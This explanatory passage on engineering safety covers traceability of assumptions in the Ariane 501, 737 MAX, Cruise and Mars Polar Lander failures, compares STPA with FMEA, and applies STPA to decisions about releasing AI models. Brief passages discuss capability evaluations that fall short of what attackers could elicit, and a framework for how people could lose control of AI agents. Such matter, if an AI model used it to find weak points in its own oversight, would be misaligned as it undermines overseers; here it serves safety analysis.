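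The faulty calculation belonged to a function that aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4 engineers had wanted this so that they could restart a late countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the function after lift-off, but the project kept it running so that the two rockets would have common software. If engineers had traced the requirement to its original reason, they would have found that it was an orphan, because the reason didn't apply to Ariane 5. They could then have switched the function off at lift-off, which would have prevented this failure, although the shutdown rule would still have been dangerous.

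### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) was software that pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing added MCAS to meet handling regulations because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled.

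Boeing recognised that MCAS might activate by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing rated this hazard "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic". The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would quickly notice the stabiliser moving, correct it, and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if the movement continued.

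The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes the assumption that pilots would take one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move only a little over one degree before they responded. The reviewers, who were experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind these times. Airline pilots in a NASA study had taken much longer.

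Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. But the engineers moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating the faulty sensor that could cause MCAS to move it, so the pilots didn't experience the other alarms that such a sensor would set off.

On 29 October 2018, one angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered it each time until the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

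On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew with a similar sensor fault used the switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor, as the procedure required. By then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Flight data suggest that the motor was later reconnected. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

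Even a perfect traceability matrix would only have linked the hazard to its "major" rating, the rating to safety requirements, and each requirement to a passed test. The assumption about pilots also reduced the evidence Boeing had to produce, since a catastrophic rating would have required much more. Such assumptions are especially dangerous because they reduce the scrutiny that might show them to be wrong.

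The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some of Boeing's requirements were not traceable and that Boeing managed its assumptions separately from the requirements. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS from high speeds to low ones in Revision D of the requirements. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the safety assessment stopped at Revision C. Boeing also did not describe the extension in its certification plans, which made the FAA less likely to notice it.

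Ordinary change control would have marked the safety assessment as suspect when Revision D appeared, but this might not have changed the hazard rating. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after Boeing decided on the low-speed change in 2016, and the rating stayed the same. A new review based on the same assumption would probably have produced the same rating. However, the joint reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, and complete documents would have made that involvement easier.

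### Cruise, 2023

Cruise designed its robotaxis to pull out of traffic after certain collisions. This is sensible after a scraped door, because a car that stops in a busy lane can cause another crash. But it assumes that the car can tell when it is safe to move.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her, then stopped. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, concluded that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore began to pull over, dragging her about six metres underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

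A perfect traceability matrix could have linked "pull over after a side impact" to its code and a passed test. This case is less clear than the other three because the collision detector's error arguably violated a requirement. But a test would have revealed the error only if someone had thought of a person lying under the car.

Ordinary driving was also unlikely to reveal it. In its recall report to the US road safety agency, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A million miles of test driving would therefore have had at most about a 10% chance of including one. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so they would stay still after a crash like this.

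### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

The software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander used sensors in the lander's legs to determine when to switch off the descent engines. Engineers knew that the sensors could give a false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres above the surface. One system requirement was that the software must not use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres from the ground.

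In 2000 a review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found that the software requirements had not properly included this part of the requirement. The software did not act on a touchdown signal until the lander was about 40 metres above the ground, but it could store a false signal from higher up. It probably switched off the engines as soon as the lander reached that height, and the lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second. The board could only call this the most probable cause because the lander sent no data during its descent.

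Better tracing might well have caught this mistake. A reviewer who tried to match each part of the system requirement to a software requirement and a test would have found a forward gap. The reason for the 12-metre limit should also have been written beside it, because the requirement did not mention false signals from the legs.

A system test could also have revealed the problem, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly. Engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. A trace matrix with change control would have marked the old result as suspect when the wiring changed.

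### Verification failures and validation failures

One way to distinguish these failures is to ask whether a system that followed its top-level requirements exactly would have avoided the accident. Mars Polar Lander probably would have, so its loss was a failure of verification. Ariane 501's navigation unit shut down exactly as specified, and nobody had specified the new trajectory, so following the requirements would not have prevented the accident and the failure was one of validation.

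Whether the A320 at Warsaw met its requirements depends on which requirement counts as the top one. The aircraft followed the rule about struts and wheels. But if the top requirement was "armed ground spoilers shall deploy once the aircraft has landed", as in the earlier example, the aircraft arguably violated it for nine seconds.

A careful reader could have found the lander's missing requirement by comparing two documents. Finding the problem with the spoiler rule also required knowing how an A320 behaves in a fast, uneven landing on a wet runway. Trace links are very useful for comparing documents, but with the spoiler rule they could only have helped someone who had that knowledge find the rule.

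Validation can also fail if testers repeat the designers' assumptions. Boeing used simulator sessions to check how pilots would respond, but left out the alarms that made the real situation confusing.

### Treating assumptions as traced items

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and give the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly recommended that the FAA require substantial support for a company's assumptions and ensure that Boeing kept them visible throughout development.

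In a trace matrix, this means giving each important assumption its own entry, with links to whatever depends on it. An entry for the 737 MAX could have looked like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption A1 | Pilots begin to counter an unwanted MCAS command within four seconds |
| What depends on it | The "major" rating and the requirements based on it |
| Evidence needed | Simulator trials with ordinary airline crews, a faulty sensor and all the resulting alarms |
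| What would refute it | Crews that take longer or follow a different procedure |
| Monitoring | Recorded data from airline flights |
| If it is wrong | Reassess the hazard rating, the design and the training |

The joint reviewers also wanted tests of what happens if A1 is false and pilots don't act as expected, for example if they fail to correct the stabiliser. If the result is a crash, engineers should try to make the design depend less on the pilots. MCAS did not compare sensors to reject a bad reading, and it had no limit on its authority that matched its hazard rating.

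Monitoring could have produced evidence against A1 before either crash. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault, a different crew noticed what the stabiliser was doing only after it had moved automatically several times. They worked through three checklists, disconnected the motor and landed safely. No one could fairly be expected to have analysed that flight before the aircraft took off again, but the FAA had more than four months between the two crashes to do so.

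Nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the existing procedure. This was a reasonable first step, but it replaced A1 with another assumption about pilots, that they would respond correctly once told what to expect, and this assumption needed its own evidence.

A large project could easily have thousands of assumptions, so engineers have to decide which ones to examine closely. The joint reviewers suggested starting with every "major" hazard that depends mainly on the crew's response and asking whether it could be catastrophic.

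Listing assumptions is also less useful when nobody realises they are making one. Boeing had written down its assumptions about pilots, and the Ariane partners had agreed on which variables to leave unprotected. In both cases, an entry like A1 would have given reviewers something specific to challenge. It is less clear that anyone at Cruise had considered that a person might be under the car. Outside reviewers can help find assumptions that nobody has noticed, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted them to examine the substance of the arguments, not just confirm that checks had been done.

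### Assumptions in AI capability assessments

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart proposed something similar for AI in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They analysed the assumptions behind AI evaluations and argued that developers should state and justify them as part of a safety case. They also proposed that regulators require a halt to development if evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or if a developer can't adequately justify its assumptions.

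A justification is easier to challenge if the developer also says what observation would prove the assumption wrong. The examples below show how this could work for three common assumptions.

The assessment assumes that the testers got at least as much out of the model as a likely attacker could. Somebody could refute this by using the same model, within the attacker's assumed budget, to reach a dangerous score that the testers had missed. Project Naptime's much higher score with GPT-4 Turbo is the kind of result to look for. A small improvement wouldn't refute the assumption if the developer had left a large enough safety margin.

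**A low score on the test task means that the model would be little help with the real task.** This assumption would be wrong if a model scored below the cut-off but helped people succeed in a realistic exercise or an actual attack. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar mistake with a healthcare model that used patients' past costs as a proxy for illness. Black patients in the US had lower costs than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Researchers could detect this by comparing the health of patients with the same score. Similarly, the developer in the earlier example could check its security puzzles against the simulated office.

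Developers who test for "precursor" capabilities assume that a model will show a weaker ability that serves as a warning before it develops the dangerous one. They treat the absence of precursors as a reason to continue training. A model that could do the dangerous task but failed the precursor test would refute this assumption. The testing schedule could also be inadequate if a model gained both abilities between two assessments.

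Barnett and Thiergart consider the assumption about precursors poorly supported. They point out that a single underlying improvement could produce both abilities at once, and that the gap between them could be smaller than expected. Results on an individual test can change quickly, as they did on AISI's Zero Energy network between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Models had already shown relevant abilities on easier networks, so this doesn't refute the assumption, but it shows that waiting for partial success on one difficult test may give little warning.

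The precursor assumption is also hard to monitor, because by the time a developer sees it fail, the model may already be dangerous. Developers can look for earlier evidence by choosing pairs of harmless tasks, one a supposed precursor to the other, and checking whether previous models learned the precursor first. If those models often learned both tasks together, developers should test more frequently or stop treating a missing precursor as evidence that further training is safe.

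## STPA and the criticism of analysing hazards part by part

Engineers can record an assumption only if somebody has noticed it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the most common hazard analyses look for parts that break, which makes important assumptions easy to miss. She developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe commands and missing feedback as well.

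### What a search for broken parts can miss

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. Engineers list how each part could fail, what would cause the failure and how it would affect everything else. Fault tree analysis starts from an event engineers want to prevent, such as "the brakes don't work", and they work out which combinations of failures could cause it. If the brakes have two circuits and either can stop the car, the tree shows that both must fail, and engineers can multiply the two probabilities.

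In the opening chapter of Leveson and Thomas's handbook, Leveson sets out when analysing hazards part by part works. The parts must operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do together. There must be no feedback loops, and engineers must be able to examine interactions two parts at a time. Failures must also be random, or their probabilities mean little. Leveson accepts that older electromechanical equipment met these conditions well enough, but argues that systems full of software and people do not.

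Leveson agrees that broken parts cause accidents, but argues that losses also occur when every part works as specified, and that a search for failed parts is likely to miss these losses. In one of the handbook's examples, Navy aircraft were carrying missiles from one place to another. As a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. Because an antenna stood between the dummy and its target, the software fired a live missile from a better position. The pilot had followed the plan, and the software had done what its designers intended, but apparently nobody knew about the substitution.

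The criticism is strongest against FMEA that considers only breakdowns. Some engineers use a software version that also covers wrong behaviour, and an analyst using it could list "fires a different missile from the one selected". But an analyst who asks how the missile selector could fail may not think of a hazard that occurs while the selector is working.

Ordinary tracing could also have prevented some of the losses that Leveson uses as examples, such as that of Mars Polar Lander.

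### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of accidents that treats safety as a control problem. A controller sends commands and uses feedback to update its "process model", which is its picture of what it controls. Accidents happen when this control fails to keep the system within safe limits. A broken sensor can cause that, but so can a misunderstanding or a badly chosen rule.

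The controller can be a program, a person or an organisation, so an AI company can apply STPA to its own decisions. In the invented example below, a committee decides whether to release a model after a capability assessment.

In the first step, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then turn the hazards into constraints:

| Item | Content | Traces back to |
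|---|---|---|
| Loss L-1 | People die or suffer serious injuries | |
| Loss L-2 | Organisations lose money or data to attackers | |
| Hazard H-1 | People outside the company can use a model whose safeguards are too weak for its dangerous abilities | L-1, L-2 |
| Hazard H-2 | The company withholds a model that defenders need to find flaws attackers can already exploit | L-2 |
| Constraint SC-1 | The company must not give outsiders access to a model unless its safeguards are strong enough for its dangerous abilities | H-1 |

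Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage, because people can review a short list and notice what is missing. Analysts can split them into more specific hazards later.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback comes back. Commands point down and feedback points up. In table form, a simple version for the release decision would be:

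| Controller | Whom or what it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Release committee | Set the release policy and a target date | The committee's decisions and reasons |
| Release committee | Deployment team | Release, restrict or withdraw the model | Test results and reports of misuse |
| Deployment team | Public service | Open or close access, switch safeguards on | Usage records |

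The committee can't observe the model's abilities directly. The committee's process model might be "this model can't help a novice attack a company network", and the capability assessment is the feedback that supports this belief.

Drawing the structure can expose a problem before any further analysis. If reports of misuse go only to the deployment team, which has no authority to withdraw the model, the people who could withdraw it may never hear about them. The diagram doesn't imply that anyone obeys the commands or that the feedback is accurate. Analysts examine both questions in later steps.

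### Unsafe commands and their causes

In the third step, analysts take each command and ask when it could lead to a hazard. There are four ways this can happen, which give four questions about the command to release a model:

| How the command could be unsafe | Unsafe control action | Traces back to |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | UCA-1: The committee does not release the model when defenders need it to find flaws attackers can already exploit | H-2 |
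| The controller gives it | UCA-2: The committee releases the model when its safeguards are too weak for its dangerous abilities | H-1 |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | UCA-3: The committee releases the model before the deployment team has switched on the safeguards | H-1 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | UCA-4: The committee leaves the model available after a new attack method has made its safeguards inadequate | H-1 |

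The last row treats release as a permission that continues until the committee ends it. That is reasonable for a model that runs on the company's own computers. But if the company publishes the weights, release is a single act that no later command can undo, so analysts would have to put all their effort into the first three rows.

Each entry describes the circumstances that make the command unsafe. Leveson and Thomas insist that these be the actual circumstances, not the controller's beliefs about them. Writing "The committee releases the model when it wrongly thinks the safeguards are adequate" would be an error, because it mixes the unsafe command with one possible cause and could hide other causes.

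Analysts also must not remove an entry because another protection exists. For example, UCA-2 stays in the table even if the company monitors accounts for misuse after release. ISO 26262 similarly requires analysts to rate a car's hazards without counting its internal safety mechanisms.

In the fourth step, analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might not have the intended effect. In one scenario for UCA-2, the chief executive sets a release date that leaves two weeks for testing. The testers finish every planned test and get low scores, but have no time to try fine-tuning. They say so in their full report. A manager prepares a one-page summary, which has room for the scores but not for the untried methods. The committee compares the scores with the threshold, as the policy requires, and approves the release.

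Everyone in this story did their job. An FMEA of the testing team might have found nothing wrong, because the problem lay in how the deadline, the summary and the decision rule worked together. The scenario leads to a new requirement:

*R-1: The summary must list the methods that testers planned or considered but did not try, and the committee must not treat an unfinished assessment as evidence that the model lacks an ability.*

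R-1 traces back to the scenario, then to UCA-2, H-1 and the two losses. The earlier matrix for the criminal-group scenario linked harm to tests and a decision. STPA adds requirements for the people who make the decision and for the information they receive.

In a scenario of the second kind, the committee could make a sound decision to order a limited release to security firms it has checked, but the deployment team could take "security firms" to mean any customer that selected that category when it signed up. The committee would therefore be required to supply a list of names, and the deployment team to confirm who has access.

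### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that STPA has been compared with older methods many times, and that in every comparison it found all the causes the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Other researchers' results are less one-sided.

The best-known comparison uses the aircraft wheel-brake example from ARP4761, aviation's guide to safety assessment. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (Fleming, Thomas and Leveson, 2015) applies STPA to the same brakes and compares the two approaches. According to an earlier report on this work, STPA identified hazards that the ARP4761 process had missed, especially ones involving software, people and operations. But the analysts were advocates of STPA, and they could read the published example before they began.

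Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist at Bielefeld University, discussed the comparison in a mailing list post, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (Ladkin, 2014). He accepts that reworking an example is a standard way to compare methods, but is "wary of overgeneralising the conclusion". Many researchers have improved a method, reworked one example and got better results. Ladkin adds that Daniel Jackson of MIT used a different technique on an example from Leveson's own book and found things that STPA had missed. A member of Ladkin's group then found more things that Jackson seemed to have missed.

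Ladkin agrees with much of Leveson's criticism. He writes that the traditional methods miss hazards that matter, and that many engineers in industry don't realise it. But he thinks engineers could improve a lot without learning a new model of accidents. His main complaint is that an engineer who finishes an FMEA has no technical way to check whether it is complete, so adding such a check would help.

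*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) offers some support for STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used all three methods, applying a different one to each of three systems (train doors, antilock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system), and wrote safety requirements for the software.

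| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all the requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Average share of the types of requirement reported | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

STPA took about 23% longer than FMEA but produced about a third more requirements. The students had little experience with safety analysis, so the result suggests that beginners can use STPA after a short course.

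The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this measure "recall", but they had no list of the requirements a perfect analysis would find. They divided each method's count by the total from all three. The three shares add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement found by two methods counted twice. A method that leads people to write more sentences would therefore score higher, even if some added little. The number of types is a better measure, and by that measure STPA's lead over FMEA was small.

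Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found even less difference. They analysed a system that warns drivers of a collision and then brakes automatically, and found 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA. By their count, both methods found 13 of the same hazards, while nine were found only with STPA and eight only with FMEA. Two of those eight concerned switching between automatic and manual braking, and both received the highest severity score. Another concerned an attacker impersonating a measuring device.

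These eight hazards are hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find. They don't show that FMEA is just as good, though, because only one person did each analysis. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience, while the STPA analyst was a researcher with about five years' experience in safety. The STPA analysis also described causes in more detail, particularly delayed or missing messages between parts.

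Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, applied STPA to a backup cooling system for spent fuel at Finland's Loviisa nuclear power plant to see whether it was worth the effort where a thorough analysis already existed. The existing FMEA listed 40 ways in which 27 components could fail, and a separate study listed four operator errors. STPA could identify all of these failures and errors, and it described the operator errors more fully. Koivisto nevertheless concluded that the benefits did not justify using STPA for the plant's risk assessment.

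One reason was that the plant needs probabilities to decide where to spend a limited safety budget, and STPA doesn't provide them or rank its scenarios. The cooling system was also simple, with valves and a pump that people operate by hand, so STPA had little chance to find complicated interactions with software. Nuclear industry experts thought the control diagram was the most useful part because it combined information from many documents into one picture that people from different fields could discuss.

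Koivisto also found the trace links hard to maintain. A late change to the control structure can affect the unsafe commands, scenarios and requirements derived from it, and tracking these in a spreadsheet was cumbersome. A company that reorganises its release committee would have the same problem.

### The FAA's evaluation

The strongest support from regulators' staff comes from an FAA-sponsored project. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how experts from the FAA, EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation authority and the United Nations' aviation agency learned STPA and tried it on real aircraft systems. About 20 experts took part, although the paper's wording could mean 20 from the FAA alone. Other teams had already analysed the systems by standard methods, and flaws had emerged in service. The participants did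 not know about those flaws, and they used STPA to find real ones that the earlier teams had overlooked.

More than two-thirds of respondents agreed on every survey question. All respondents thought STPA was a stronger way to identify assumptions about automation and people. Most thought it would catch the problems of the 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, though some had missed part of the discussion of those accidents. Participants recommended making STPA part of safety assessments.

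This enthusiasm calls for some caution, partly because John Thomas, the lead author, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. The systems had flaws that the standard methods had missed, so on those flaws STPA could look better than the standard methods but not worse. A fairer test would also include flaws that the standard methods had caught, to see whether STPA missed any. The project didn't cover a full certification, and its report states that it is not FAA policy.

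Thomas and Van Houdt also describe a case that is harder to dismiss, in which Rolls-Royce applied STPA in 2014 to an engine control system that had already passed its reviews and two years of flight tests. The analysis identified 30 more causes of unsafe behaviour. Regulators later approved control systems with the same intended functions on other aircraft, without an STPA analysis. Twice in service, such a system unexpectedly shut down both engines in the way the 2014 analysis had described. The fixes made after the second event matched ones proposed in the STPA analysis years earlier.

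The analysis came first, so hindsight can't explain that result. But advocates of STPA chose which case to report. To judge how useful STPA's warnings usually are, one would also need to know how many of them, on this system and others, described things that could never happen.

The participants said that a company that voluntarily uses any better method and finds new dangers has little reason to show the results to a regulator that accepts the old method. Showing them could delay approval and invite questions that competitors don't face. AI developers that choose their own methods may have the same incentive to withhold results.

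### How much depends on the analyst

Thomas and Van Houdt write that an STPA team should include a qualified facilitator, typically someone who has spent years leading large projects. They say success is limited without suitable training and an experienced facilitator. Part of STPA's apparent advantage may therefore come from the facilitators' skill. The student experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since nobody in it was an expert.

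Even the number of results depends on the analyst. Koivisto points out that one person might combine several similar causes into one scenario while another lists them separately. Counts such as 22 hazards against 21, or 30 new causes, are therefore only a rough guide to how much a method has found.

### Applying STPA to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether STPA works for AI by applying it to three systems. The first would warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, the second learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and the third is a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps could be applied to AI but needed some changes, which they collected in a guideline.

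An audit of the sepsis model alone might find its warnings accurate enough but miss that a doctor could misread one or trust it too much. The control structure also depends on the hospital's rules. A warning is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but it is in effect a command from the model if the hospital requires them to follow it.

Rismani and colleagues see traceability as one of the main benefits, because the links lead from a harm to the people who could prevent it. A missed case of sepsis might trace back to a gap in the data, a weakness in the model or a doctor who didn't understand the warning. The links show both causes if two of these were necessary for the harm.

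They also describe a cause of loss that traditional STPA does not usually consider. An AI system's abilities can outgrow its safeguards after a company retrains or updates it, or after people find new uses for it. UCA-4 in the release example could arise this way.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use the same accident model to study how people could lose control of AI systems. For each part of a control loop, they provide prompts about how the characteristics of AI could weaken it. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

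Barrett and colleagues analyse a simple control loop in operation. Their analysis does not yet fully address groups of AI agents or systems that improve themselves, and they consider it an open question whether the framework would work for AI far more capable than today's. They also leave aside whether anyone should train or deploy more capable models, which is the question the release committee has to answer. Their prompts would therefore be most useful for decisions about control after release.

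In 2026, *RL-STPA* adapted STPA to reinforcement learning, which was used to train the insulin system. The same year, Carlucci and colleagues reviewed published AI governance documents and listed about 50 gaps. The list gives companies and regulators specific questions to answer, but a control missing from published documents may still exist inside a company.

### Whether STPA supplies the missing list

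General-purpose models have no complete list of requirements. STPA doesn't need one because it starts from losses and commands, which are much easier to count than uses. If an AI company identifies 12 commands that affect the release and use of its models, the four types of unsafe control action give 48 questions. A reviewer can check whether somebody has answered each one.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", but that claim doesn't cover the circumstances in which a command is unsafe, which have no such limit. Under UCA-2, the committee must not release a model whose safeguards are too weak for its dangerous abilities. UCA-2 doesn't identify those abilities or include tests for them, so the developer still needs harm scenarios and evaluation tasks. STPA can help get the evaluation results to the right people in a usable form.

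The questions do make some omissions easier to notice. For the anti-theft device, an analyst would have to ask when disabling a car could be unsafe or unwanted. That leads to the narrower question of when a parked car might move without a thief. Tow trucks come to mind quickly, and ferries might too. A general request to list everything that could go wrong would help the analyst much less.

The backward links can also reveal omissions in the first step. Suppose that in the third step an analyst considers the command to withdraw a model and writes "the committee withdraws the model without warning while hospitals are using it to check prescriptions". This is clearly dangerous, but it is an orphan because it traces to neither H-1 nor H-2. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, the analyst should consider adding a hazard or revising the existing ones.

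No such check works for a controller missing from the diagram. If another company hosts copies of the model and can change who has access, but the diagram omits that company, nobody will ask the four questions about its commands. The analyst also chooses where the system ends. Rismani and colleagues found this especially difficult for the image generators because "use of the demo" was too vague for them to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard. They narrowed the boundary to making and sharing a particular output, such as a storyboard, which made the analysis possible but excluded other uses.

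STPA therefore moves much of the problem to drawing the control structure. This is still an improvement for release decisions, because a company can identify who gives commands within its own organisation far more easily than it can list everything its model might do. It helps less with the model's unknown abilities.

Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, work on the same system and compare their lists. The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards they all missed. In Sulaman and colleagues' comparison, the STPA analyst found 22 hazards, including 13 of the 21 on the FMEA list, or 62%. If that analyst also found 62% of all the hazards, the total would be about 36. The two lists together contained 30, so about six would still be missing.

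The real number is probably higher, because a hazard that is easy for one analyst to find is usually easy for another. Both analysts also worked from the same description of the system, so they could easily have missed the same hazards if the description left something out. At an AI company, each analyst should therefore draw their own control structure before seeing anyone else's.
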